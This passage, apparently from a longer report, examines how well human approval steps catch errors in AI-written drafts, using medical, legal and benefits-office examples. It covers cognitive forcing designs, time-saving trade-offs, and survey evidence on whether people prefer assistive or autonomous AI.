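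Time pressure makes this worse. Biro and Ratwani write that primary care physicians spend more than half their day on messages and documentation, and that automation bias is more common among overworked people. In a second simulation, physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each AI-written consultation note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend about an hour and a half correcting notes. Busy professionals, who have the most to gain from a drafting tool, may therefore have the least time to check its drafts.

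In the second simulation, two pairs, each with a physician and a researcher playing the patient, read out 11 scripts while two AI systems took notes. The 44 notes contained 127 errors, and omissions of things the pair had discussed were the most common type. Biro and Ratwani point out that missing content can be harder to spot than wrong content, because the reader has to remember or look for something that isn't on the page.

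The messaging study is only weak evidence that omissions are harder to catch, because the physicians had trouble with every type of error. Fifteen of the 20 failed to address the child's possible ketoacidosis, but at least 13 also missed the misspelled medicine, which was visible in the text. A difference of one or two people in a group of 20 means very little.

Approvers can also miss errors because their knowledge is out of date. A physician who has not heard about a change in vaccination guidance will approve the old advice however carefully she reads it. Telling her to be more vigilant would not help, but the draft could include a link to the current guidance, which might.

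### Who takes the blame

If approvers miss errors for these predictable reasons, it may be unfair to blame them. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Elish compares the operator to the crumple zone that protects the driver in a car crash, except that the operator protects the technology. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

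In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them, so the requirement creates a false sense of security. It makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and helps the agency and the vendor avoid accountability for the harm the algorithm does.

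The benefits letter shows how this could happen. The software left out the hospital exception, but the office chose that software and set the officer's target of thirty letters a day. If the claimant complains, a manager who checks the log will find only the officer's name and the time she approved the refusal. The manager could call the mistake human error and change nothing about the tool or the target.

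The strength of the criticism depends on what the approver could reasonably have found. It is weak in most cases of invented citations, because a lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two. It is stronger when no link would reveal an omission, or when the approver had no time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case in between. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The judge did not excuse him for signing it, but treated his situation as different and imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

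Defenders of approval can reply that an imperfect check is better than none. In the example of 1,000 drafts, the physicians stop about 13 faulty replies that would otherwise reach patients, and one might concern a child who needs urgent treatment. The researcher Danielle Bitterman calls human review "an essential safety step" in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, but adds that it is not a complete solution.

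This reply assumes that the office would use the same tool with or without approval, which Green's argument gives reason to doubt. Suppose the office would reject a tool that produces 60 faulty drafts in 1,000 if nobody checked them, but accepts it because staff must approve every draft. If staff miss 66.6% of the faulty drafts, about 40 would go out, as many as from an unchecked tool that produces 40 faulty drafts in 1,000. Approval would take up staff time without protecting anyone better than the more accurate tool would alone.

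Approval also keeps a named person answerable, which may make it harder for them to blame someone with less power. In a Colorado case summarised by Vaquill AI, a lawyer discovered the problem with his filing before a hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed a legal intern. The disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, with all but 90 days stayed. Holding him responsible was reasonable because he knew about the error and could have corrected it.

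The officer and her office can both be responsible for the error. She may be at fault for signing without a quick look at regulation 12. The office is responsible for relying on her to find an exception that the draft gave her no reason to look for, especially if it has never tested how many such errors its staff catch.

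## Designing an approval step worth its time

If the office wants the benefits officer to catch more errors, it can change what she must do to approve a draft. Other designs take minutes rather than the second needed to press "approve", but they can draw her attention to faults she would miss if she only clicked.

| What the step demands | What the officer does with the refusal letter | What it could expose |
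|---|---|---|
| One click | Presses "approve" | Nothing, unless she chooses to look further |
| Confirming each claim | Checks each of the four factual statements against its source | Regulation 12 is about changes of address |
| Answering a question about the draft | Says what the refusal takes for granted, such as that no exception applies | Possibly the hospital exception |
| Answering first | Reads the file and records "accept" or "refuse", with a reason, before the draft appears | Possibly both faults, if she knows the rules |

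Islam and colleagues, who studied the literature review tool CoSLR, argue that designers should decide explicitly how much checking a checkpoint demands.

### Making people think first

The last two designs in the table use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Doctors already use it in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

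In one experiment, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. The ordinary designs immediately showed the suggestion with an explanation. In the three forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

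| Help from the AI | Removed the right ingredient, all questions | Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those with no AI. Forcing barely changed overall accuracy. By a rough calculation from these averages, when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing may therefore have led them to reject some good suggestions, though the gap could be due to chance.

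The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait, which would be much easier to add to a drafting tool.

Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The detailed results are milder. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system could have been due to chance. A clearer warning is that people who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

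Forcing also seems to work better for some people than for others. It helped most participants spot the right ingredient, but when the AI was wrong, only those who enjoy effortful thinking gave significantly more fully correct answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they did particularly little for people who dislike effortful thinking.

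### Tests on AI-written drafts

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on AI-assisted writing in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In July and August 2025, 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed five drafts by GPT-4o, each with a plan listing the steps the AI would follow. Three of the five contained planted errors. One group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth was given no questions.

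People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who considered changes accepted the most. That difference was significant (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from the group with no questions. The evidence that forcing works better than a plain review is therefore weak.

As published, a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks conflicts with the raw results. The group given the assumptions questions had the highest raw accuracy, but the adjusted analysis put their odds of an accurate judgement at 0.45 times those of the group given no questions. It also found faulty drafts easier to judge than sound ones, while the raw results showed the opposite. This may be because the analysis coded accurate and inaccurate answers the wrong way round. If so, it would support the assumptions questions.

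Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, even though the "what if" group missed the most errors. The groups reported similar mental effort, so the "what if" questions were not simply easier.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft themselves or telling the AI what to change. Giving the AI instructions took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors.

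An office that chooses an approval step by asking staff which version they prefer could therefore end up with the one that protects claimants least. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, too, the group with the most trust missed the most errors. But professionals who find a step tedious may click through it or stop using the tool. Extra effort doesn't guarantee protection, as the "what if" questions show. The step has to direct the reader towards the kind of error the draft is likely to contain.

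### What a draft saves

Checking also uses up the time that a drafting tool is supposed to save. A simple formula shows how much is left:

Time saved = writing time − reading time − checking time − expected repair time

Suppose a letter takes 12 minutes to write, while its AI draft takes 2 minutes to read and 1 minute per source to check. Repairs average 1 minute per draft, which could mean that one draft in ten needs ten minutes of work.

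| Sources to check | Calculation (minutes) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 − 2 − 5 − 1 | 4 minutes |
| 9 | 12 − 2 − 9 − 1 | None |
| 10 | 12 − 2 − 10 − 1 | −1 minute |

With ten sources, the officer would be quicker writing the letter herself. But if showing the relevant passage cut checking time by 28%, as it did in Irons and colleagues' experiment, checking ten sources would take 7.2 minutes and the draft would save her 1.8 minutes.

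The formula doesn't count the harm from errors that get through. An officer who opens no sources saves nine minutes on every letter, including the wrong refusal. The formula also assumes she uses the draft. If she reads a draft, rejects it and writes her own letter, she loses the two minutes she spent reading. If she uses one draft in five, saving four minutes, and reads and rejects the other four, she loses four minutes overall.

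Short messages leave less time to save. According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026), clinicians in one evaluation took about 3.6 minutes to write a reply to a patient, and nurses about 6.4. With the same two minutes for reading and one for repair, a clinician would save about 36 seconds, not counting any time spent checking sources.

AI drafting can save more time on longer documents. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combines 17 studies that counted the time clinicians spent editing AI-written text. Sixteen found that AI notably reduced documentation time, and the exception concerned replies to patients' messages. The size of the effect varied widely, and the pattern of results suggests that studies with disappointing findings may be missing from the literature.

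AI can also save a lot of time while making many errors. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a Japanese hospital where AI cut the median time for a rehabilitation discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10. But when reviewers examined 11 summaries for safety, nine contained at least one error that a therapist needed to check.

### Drafts for patients' messages

Replies to patients have produced the most field data on AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, all American, seven of which took place in live medical record systems. It reports average use of no more than 20% in the pilots. One pilot reached 35.8% in a follow-up period, after nurses had joined. In the same pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, far below the 45% of debt advice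 letters that Money Advice Trust found ready to send. Acceptance therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. It also warns that drafts may create new mental work. Mostly the same team wrote both reviews, and the reviews cover some of the same studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

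Two of the best-documented pilots took place in California in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 physicians in San Diego, who received the tool at different times, with 70 who did not have it.

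| Study | Share of drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 20% | No significant change |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | Not reported | Reading time up 21.8%; no significant change in reply time |
| *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* | 19.4% | Turnaround 6.76% shorter |
| A longer pilot described by Wang and Wang | 38% | 13 seconds saved on average (23 for support staff, 3 for clinicians) |

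The San Diego physicians' replies were also 17.9% longer. The physicians spent only a few extra seconds reading each message, but they typically took little more than a minute to write a reply, so a draft could save them little time.

The tool may not have caused the shorter turnaround in the third study, in New York, because professionals chose which drafts to use and may have used them for easier messages. The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135.42% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone. The researchers could not tell how often professionals read drafts they did not use. They suggest drafting replies only to selected messages, which would avoid some of this wasted reading.

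Drafts from newer systems may need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages and expected to edit those from two systems run by their own institution less than drafts from Epic, whose software most of the pilots used. These were expectations, though, and the study still found human review necessary because the clinical advice occasionally raised concerns.

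### Relief without saved time

Clinicians at Stanford reported much less strain even though their replies took as long as before. Among the 73 who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the average task load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. Work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing, even when it takes the same time. A doctor may know the answer at once but still have to find words a worried patient will understand. One participant said the tool helped with this "translation", which they had never noticed doing. A draft can also make an awkward message easier to send. A San Diego physician liked the empathetic tone because "it makes me feel better sending it".

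The time records may also have missed a small saving. Clinicians left most of the Stanford drafts unused, so any time saved on the rest would barely change the average. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the study could not rule out a saving of about half a minute per draft used.

But the relief may have had other causes. The pilot had no comparison group, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty of the tool and the knowledge of being studied could have improved the scores. Clinicians used, on average, fewer than nine drafts each over the five weeks. Even if survey respondents used more, that is a small amount of help to explain a 14-point fall in task load.

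Relief can be a good reason to keep a tool, since exhausted clinicians are more likely to leave or cut their hours, but it does not show that they review drafts carefully. A doctor may feel less tired because the draft supplied the polite opening, or because she no longer works out for herself what might be wrong with the patient. A workload survey would show the same improvement in either case.

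### Where to spend the effort

Professionals can save time by reserving most of their checking for drafts that could do serious harm. Suppose five of the officer's thirty letters refuse support. Spending two extra minutes on every letter would take an hour, while spending six extra minutes on each refusal would take half an hour. The software can identify a refusal without assessing whether it is correct, so this rule does not depend on the AI's estimate of its own accuracy.

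Wang and Wang recommend that hospitals evaluate AI errors by severity and audit some outputs at random and others according to risk. They describe their framework as unvalidated, and it covers how a hospital monitors a tool, not what each approver must do. Matching approval effort to a draft's risk therefore remains a proposal. It could fail when the risk is hard to see. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, one faulty draft treated signs of a possible blood clot as routine, and a tool that sorted messages by the same reasoning might have required only a click to approve it. Random audits of supposedly safe drafts would help reveal such mistakes.

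If the tool asked for approval once per document instead of once per action, the officer would not have to approve the search, the choice of rules and the wording separately. In the nearest test, Yan's, approving every action of an AI agent had no clear advantage over approving only selected ones. That test did not involve documents, so the effect on errors in drafts is unknown. The officer could also easily approve a whole letter after checking only one of its claims.

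The approval screen should therefore show the evidence as well as the button. The refusal letter could appear on the left and its supporting passages on the right, with a visible gap beside the statement about the reminder. The list of unused documents from the claimant's file and the question about exceptions could appear below, so the officer sees both before she can approve.

Researchers have tested parts of this design separately. Sources helped people reject wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and passages made checks faster in Irons and colleagues'. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. That supports making the evidence easy to reach. Participants in the CoSLR survey asked for clearer links to evidence. But none of these studies measured how many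 errors professionals catch when sources and a required approval appear on the same screen. Locking the "approve" button until the officer has opened every passage would show only that she opened them, and might teach her to click through them quickly.

An office could plant errors in some drafts to find out whether its approvers are reading them. A high share of drafts sent unchanged could reflect either good drafts or careless review. Planted errors would help distinguish the two, because the office would know which drafts were wrong. Biro and colleagues, Irons and colleagues, and Ghosh and colleagues all used deliberately faulty material to measure error detection, so the method works in experiments. Using it routinely on live drafts is a proposal, and the software would have to stop every planted error from reaching a claimant.

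The office would also need to plant enough errors. If its staff missed 10 of 30, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%. That range gives a rough picture of a team, but three or four errors per person are too few to rank individuals. The errors should include omissions as well as wrong dates, or staff could score well and still miss the hospital exception. Planting errors regularly might also keep staff alert by making faults less rare, though it could equally cause resentment.

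A second reviewer is the most expensive remedy. If each reviewer independently missed 66.6% of faulty drafts, as the physicians did on average, both would miss about 44%. Of 40 faulty drafts in 1,000, about 18 would go out, compared with 27 with one reviewer. The benefit would probably be smaller, because both people read the same fluent draft and each may rely on the other to check it. Citizens Advice has supervisors review Caddy's drafts before advisers see them, but the accounts of that system include no comparison of error rates with and without the second person.

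In the illustrative letter with five sources, a second reviewer who repeated all the reading and checking would take seven minutes, turning a saving of four minutes into a loss of three. An office could justify that more easily for refusals than for acknowledgements. The second reviewer would be more independent if she read the claimant's file and recorded her own decision before opening the draft, but this would take even longer.

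## The preference for assistive over autonomous AI

Even a quick approval step puts a human decision between an AI drafting tool and the person who receives the letter. Research on AI in general suggests that people want that human decision because they tend to prefer assistive AI to autonomous AI. If this preference extends to drafting tools, it could explain some of the trust people place in approval steps, even when approvers catch few errors.

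A fair comparison keeps the task the same and changes only who does what. The benefits office could handle the late claim for help with rent in four ways.

| Arrangement | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| Human alone | The officer reads the file and decides |
| Human first, then AI | The officer decides, then AI checks her decision |
| AI first, then human | AI drafts a refusal, and the officer approves, edits or rejects it |
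| AI alone | AI refuses the claim and sends the letter |

In a drafting tool with an approval step, the AI works first and the human second. The preference for assistive AI is a preference for this arrangement, or the reverse order, over AI alone. Whether people would prefer a human working without AI is a separate question. Most studies include only some of these four arrangements.

### The same task done by AI, a human or both

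*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person rated how much they would trust an AI agent, a human worker and a human-AI team to complete each of nine everyday tasks. The tasks were drawn from a pool of 45 that ranged from finding recipes to suggesting diagnoses.

| Who would do the task | Mean trust (five-point scale) |
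|---|---|
| AI agent | 3.02 |
| Human worker | 3.41 |
| Human-AI team | 3.43 |

People trusted the human-AI team 0.41 points more than the AI agent, as the preference for assistive AI would predict, but only 0.02 points more than a human working without AI. In this survey, the preference for assistive AI looks much like a preference for having a human involved. Respondents also couldn't tell from the word "team" who had the final say.

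The participants were open to using AI in their tasks. When asked how much of each task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it, they chose "a lot" or "the entire amount" in 40.8% of cases and "none" or "a little" in 33.7%. They wanted AI to do the whole task in 25.3% of cases involving communication but only 11.1% of those involving professional work, and a letter to a claimant involves both.

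People who wanted at least some AI involvement then described in their own words how the AI should work. Of the 2,156 answers that could be classified, 66.2% described help or collaboration and 48.0% described the AI carrying out the task itself. Both appeared in 25.6% of answers, so about 41% described only help or collaboration and about 22% described only the AI doing the task.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and humans keep final authority over important decisions. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another, given a research task, asked for "page numbers and a hyperlink to exactly where in a PDF" the information came from.

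Such requests were rare, though. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or another form of control for the human, and 3.3% asked for sources, reasoning or proof that the AI had done something. Demand is probably higher, because people who ask for "help" with an email may assume they will read it before it goes out. More people might have chosen approval and sources if the survey had offered them as options. The survey gives good evidence that people want AI to help them, but much weaker evidence that they want an approval step or citations in particular.

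The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI. About 62% viewed it positively, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

### Having the last word and taking the lead

Wheeler and colleagues argue that a single scale from "human" to "automated" hides four separate choices. They distinguish execution (how much of the task the AI performs), collaboration (how involved the human stays during the task), leadership (how much the AI directs the work) and authority (whether important actions still need human approval).

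In the refusal letter example, the tool searches the file, picks the regulation and writes the text, so it does nearly all the execution and most of the leading. The officer joins only at the end, but she has the authority to stop the letter. In a survey that asked whether AI was assistive or autonomous, this tool would have to count as assistive, although it does almost all the work.

Survey respondents seemed less willing to let AI lead than to let it do the work. Their desire for AI to take the leading role in a team averaged 2.65 on a five-point scale. How much collaboration they thought a task needed did not predict how much of it they wanted AI to do, once the analysis adjusted for trust and other factors. Someone may want the AI to write the whole letter and still want to be involved while it chooses the rules, which an approval step at the end doesn't allow.

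### The Human Agency Scale

The most detailed evidence from people thinking about their own jobs is in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, for which Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. The survey covered 844 tasks that involve a computer, such as analysing a borrower's credit data, and workers rated only tasks they knew. The researchers asked each worker to think about job security and enjoyment before saying how much they wanted AI to take over a task.

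Shao and colleagues devised the five-level Human Agency Scale to measure human involvement. The definitions in their paper are more specific than the wording the workers saw.

| Level | Definition | What workers could choose |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI handles the task entirely on its own | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best | Limited collaboration needed |
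| H3 | AI and human are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone | Moderate collaboration needed |
| H4 | AI requires human input to complete the task | Considerable collaboration needed |
| H5 | AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | Essential collaboration needed |

H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, or 45.2%. Shao and colleagues describe this as the level of involvement workers desire, but the question asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively" if AI assisted with it. A worker happy to hand over a task might still choose H3 because she thinks the AI would get it wrong without her. H3 is also the middle of the scale, where people with no strong opinion tend to settle. The result is therefore stronger evidence that workers expect to share many tasks with AI than that they would choose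 to.

The same workers were fairly open to automation. Their average desire to have AI do a task was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of tasks. The average was rarely extreme, reaching 4 out of 5 for only 7.1% of tasks and falling to 2 or below for 6.2%. When workers were at least moderately in favour, their most common reason, given in 69.4% of cases, was that automation would free up time for more valuable work.

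These two findings are compatible. The 45.2% is a share of occupations and comes from a question about collaboration, while the 46.1% is a share of tasks and comes from a question about automation. As in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people can want AI to do a great deal and still expect to work with it.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts to rate the tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks and the same amount for 26.9%, which leaves about a quarter where they wanted less. Workers may know about complications that the experts missed, or the experts may have had a better idea of what AI could do. The ratings date from the first half of 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since then, so the gap may now be wider.

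A drafting tool's place on this scale is not obvious. If the officer only reads a finished letter and presses "approve", the tool has needed very little from her, which sounds like H2. An equal partnership (H3) would presumably give her a part in choosing the rules and weighing the evidence. The popularity of H3 therefore supports more involvement than an approval step provides. Researchers using CoSLR likewise wanted more chances to intervene.

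People who work with words were among the most reluctant to hand over their tasks. Editing was the only occupation in which workers most often chose H5. In arts, design and media, average desire for automation was above the midpoint for only 17.1% of tasks. One worker in that sector wanted AI to take over tedious parts of the workflow but added, "No content creation." A benefits officer usually uses letters to communicate decisions, so she may feel less strongly about who writes them.

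Some workers wanted to check the AI's work because they doubted its accuracy. One imagined an assistant that did research, but said, "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy." These workers might stop checking if the tool became reliable enough.

### What a clinician's presence is worth

When surveys ask people whether they want a human involved, they can say yes without giving anything up. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, made people weigh human involvement against other things they might want. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth would photograph the rash and an AI model would suggest a diagnosis.

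Each person then saw six pairs of possible visits and chose one from each pair. The visits varied at random in six features, including whether a clinician was present and how well the AI performed. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a visit, averaged over the others.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it |
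|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
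| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | No such approval | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No such certification | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +7.8 points |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but their comparison favors that conclusion because it starts from an AI that is worse than a general practitioner. Moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence added. A hospital with a poor AI would therefore attract more patients by replacing it with an excellent one than by adding a clinician, but if its AI already matched a general practitioner, it would gain more from the clinician.

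If the effects simply add up, people would be about as willing to accept an AI that works alone and is as good as a general practitioner as they would a worse AI working with a clinician. The design cannot confirm this for any particular combination, or show whether people cared less about the clinician when the AI was excellent.

The researchers used the clinician's presence to represent oversight by someone who could change or reject the AI's diagnosis, but the descriptions said only whether a clinician would be present during the visit. Some people may have wanted a clinician to check the diagnosis, while others may have wanted one to examine the rash properly or answer their questions. The 18.4 points cover all these benefits. A hidden approval step, such as an officer approving a letter to a claimant they never meet, would provide only the check.

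All the visits cost the same, so people did not have to pay more to choose a clinician. No visit offered a clinician without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have preferred to avoid AI altogether.

### When AI help lowers trust

Other studies have included a physician working without AI, with mixed results. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments. In some, people trusted a physician with AI as much as a physician alone, while in others, learning about the AI made the physician seem less competent, empathetic or trustworthy. Some evidence suggests that trust declines steadily from physician alone, to physician with AI, to AI alone. If so, people would prefer assistive to autonomous AI even if they liked neither.

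Schaffernak and colleagues suspected that the results depended on how the physician used the AI. They asked people in Germany, 489 in one experiment and 570 in another, to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in images of the eye, while in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment included versions in which the doctor formed an opinion before looking at the AI's output.

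| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision, first experiment (1 to 7) | Trust in the decision, second experiment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| AI highlighted features, and the doctor considered everything together | 5.37 | 5.51 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, and the doctor considered everything together | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| The doctor judged first, then saw the features AI highlighted | Not tested | 5.54 |
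| The doctor judged first, then saw the diagnosis AI suggested | Not tested | 5.35 |

In both experiments, people trusted the decision less when the AI had suggested a diagnosis alongside the other evidence than when the doctor used no AI. The gap was about 0.3 points, or 5% of the scale's range, and it disappeared when the doctor judged first. Having the AI highlight features did not lower trust, and in the second experiment it raised trust above the level for a doctor without AI.

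The doctor made the final decision in every version, including the ones people trusted least, so leaving the decision to the doctor was not enough to make AI help as acceptable as no AI. Many people said they also cared whether the AI could have swayed the doctor. One wanted the doctor to give an opinion first and "not be primed by the AI's suggestion". That worry is reasonable, given how many physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation sent faulty drafts.

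A drafting tool resembles the least trusted version because it gives the officer a finished refusal and the evidence before she has formed a view. The design in which she records "accept" or "refuse" before seeing the draft is closer to the versions where the doctor judged first. It might therefore help her notice the hospital exception. It might also reassure claimants, but only if the office told them about it.

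*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) reports an even clearer preference for putting the human first. In November 2025, 524 American adults chose the arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis.

| Arrangement | Share who trusted it most |
|---|---|
| The doctor decides using only their own expertise | 62.8% |
| The doctor decides first, then uses AI to confirm | 26.7% |
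| AI decides first, then the doctor reviews and confirms | 7.8% |
| No preference, or don't know | 2.7% |

Fewer than one person in twelve most trusted the order that a drafting tool uses, in which the AI goes before the doctor. Among those who chose an arrangement with AI, more than three quarters wanted the doctor to go first.

Respondents could choose only one answer, so the survey shows which arrangement they preferred but not by how much. Someone could trust all three and still prefer the doctor alone. The respondents also came from a commercial panel that does not represent the country. Almost two thirds were men, and more than nine in ten described how a doctor had reacted when they brought up information from AI, so either this group used AI for health questions unusually often or some people answered carelessly. Kirchberger also asked only about complex diagnoses, and people might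 be more comfortable with AI in a reply confirming an appointment.

### A human presence or a human decision

The medical studies each leave out part of the comparison that matters for a drafting tool.

| Study | Human alone | Human with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bracic and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Schaffernak and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in several versions | No |
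| Kirchberger | Yes | Yes, in both orders | No |

Only Wheeler and colleagues asked people to rate all three, and their results suggest that the human accounts for most of the difference. Switching from autonomous to assistive AI takes the decision away from the machine, but it also brings in a person. The studies don't show which change people like, so the preference is hard to use as an explanation for trust in approval steps.

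An experiment could test whether people want contact with a human or want a human to have authority over the decision. One group of claimants would hear that AI alone decides their claim. A second would hear that AI decides, and that an officer will phone them to explain the decision but cannot change it. A third would hear that the officer decides with the help of an AI draft. If the phone call raised trust as much as the officer's decision did, people would mainly want human contact. If only the officer's decision raised trust, they would want human authority, which an approval step supplies.

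The question is different for the officer because she is the human in the arrangement. The forecasting experiments are closer to her position, because the people who chose the model could also adjust it. Even so, being able to adjust it did not guarantee a better result.

The term "assistive AI" covers both an officer who reads the whole file and one who approves thirty letters in ten minutes. People who say they prefer it may be picturing the careful officer. Many already suspect that actual review is less careful, since 81.1% of Kirchberger's respondents were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely too much on AI without questioning it. A general preference for assistive AI therefore doesn't show that claimants would be content with a particular office's approval step if they could see how it worked.

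### Stated comfort and actual use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people imagining AI rather than using it, and what people say can differ from what they do. In the first of Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments, the AI's suggested diagnosis lowered trust, but people were about as willing to follow the doctor's advice as without AI. Each visit ended with a worrying result, so following the advice may have seemed safer whatever people thought of the method.

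EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* reports a similar mismatch from a survey in several countries. People say they do not trust AI but use it anyway, and 16% had used AI that acts on their behalf in the previous six months. EY advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in describing demand as strong. Using an autonomous service also doesn't show that people prefer it, because it may be the cheapest or only option.

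*Who lets AI take over* (2026) found that people's willingness to hand socially important roles to AI differed by nearly 30 percentage points between countries, even after adjusting for their beliefs and feelings about AI. For every role, women were less willing than men to delegate, especially in medicine and education. The strength of the preference for assistive AI in Germany or the United States may therefore be a poor guide to its strength elsewhere, and a national average may not fit a particular office's staff or clients.

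### The professional's side of the preference

Patients and claimants have different reasons from professionals to care about who decides. A claimant benefits from a human check without doing any of the work, while the officer handling the claim has to do the checking, may be blamed for a mistake and might worry about her job if the tool could work without her. The workers in Shao and colleagues' study were in a position more like the officer's, and they wanted less automation for tasks they enjoyed or associated with losing their jobs. A professional who insists on approving every draft may be protecting her work as well as judging the tool.

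Evidence from professionals who use AI is consistent with a preference for keeping the final say. The emergency and intensive-care clinicians interviewed in Atlanta insisted on being able to override a recommendation. But they were comparing tools they could overrule with tools they could not, and wanting to be able to overrule AI is not the same as trusting it more. Shao and colleagues asked workers about AI in their own jobs, but not about a particular tool or an approval screen. None of these studies had professionals work with two versions of the same drafting tool, one that waited for approval and one that sent its letters without it.

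The two sides could also want different things from the same tool. Participants in the medical studies trusted a decision more when the doctor judged first, but a doctor with fifty messages to answer may prefer to start from a draft because that saves time. Schaffernak and colleagues acknowledge that judging first may be less efficient. In the earlier example, a draft with five sources saved the officer four minutes. If she needed five minutes to read the file and record her own decision before opening the draft, she would finish a minute later than if she had written the letter herself.

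## Why people prefer assistive AI, and whether the preference lasts

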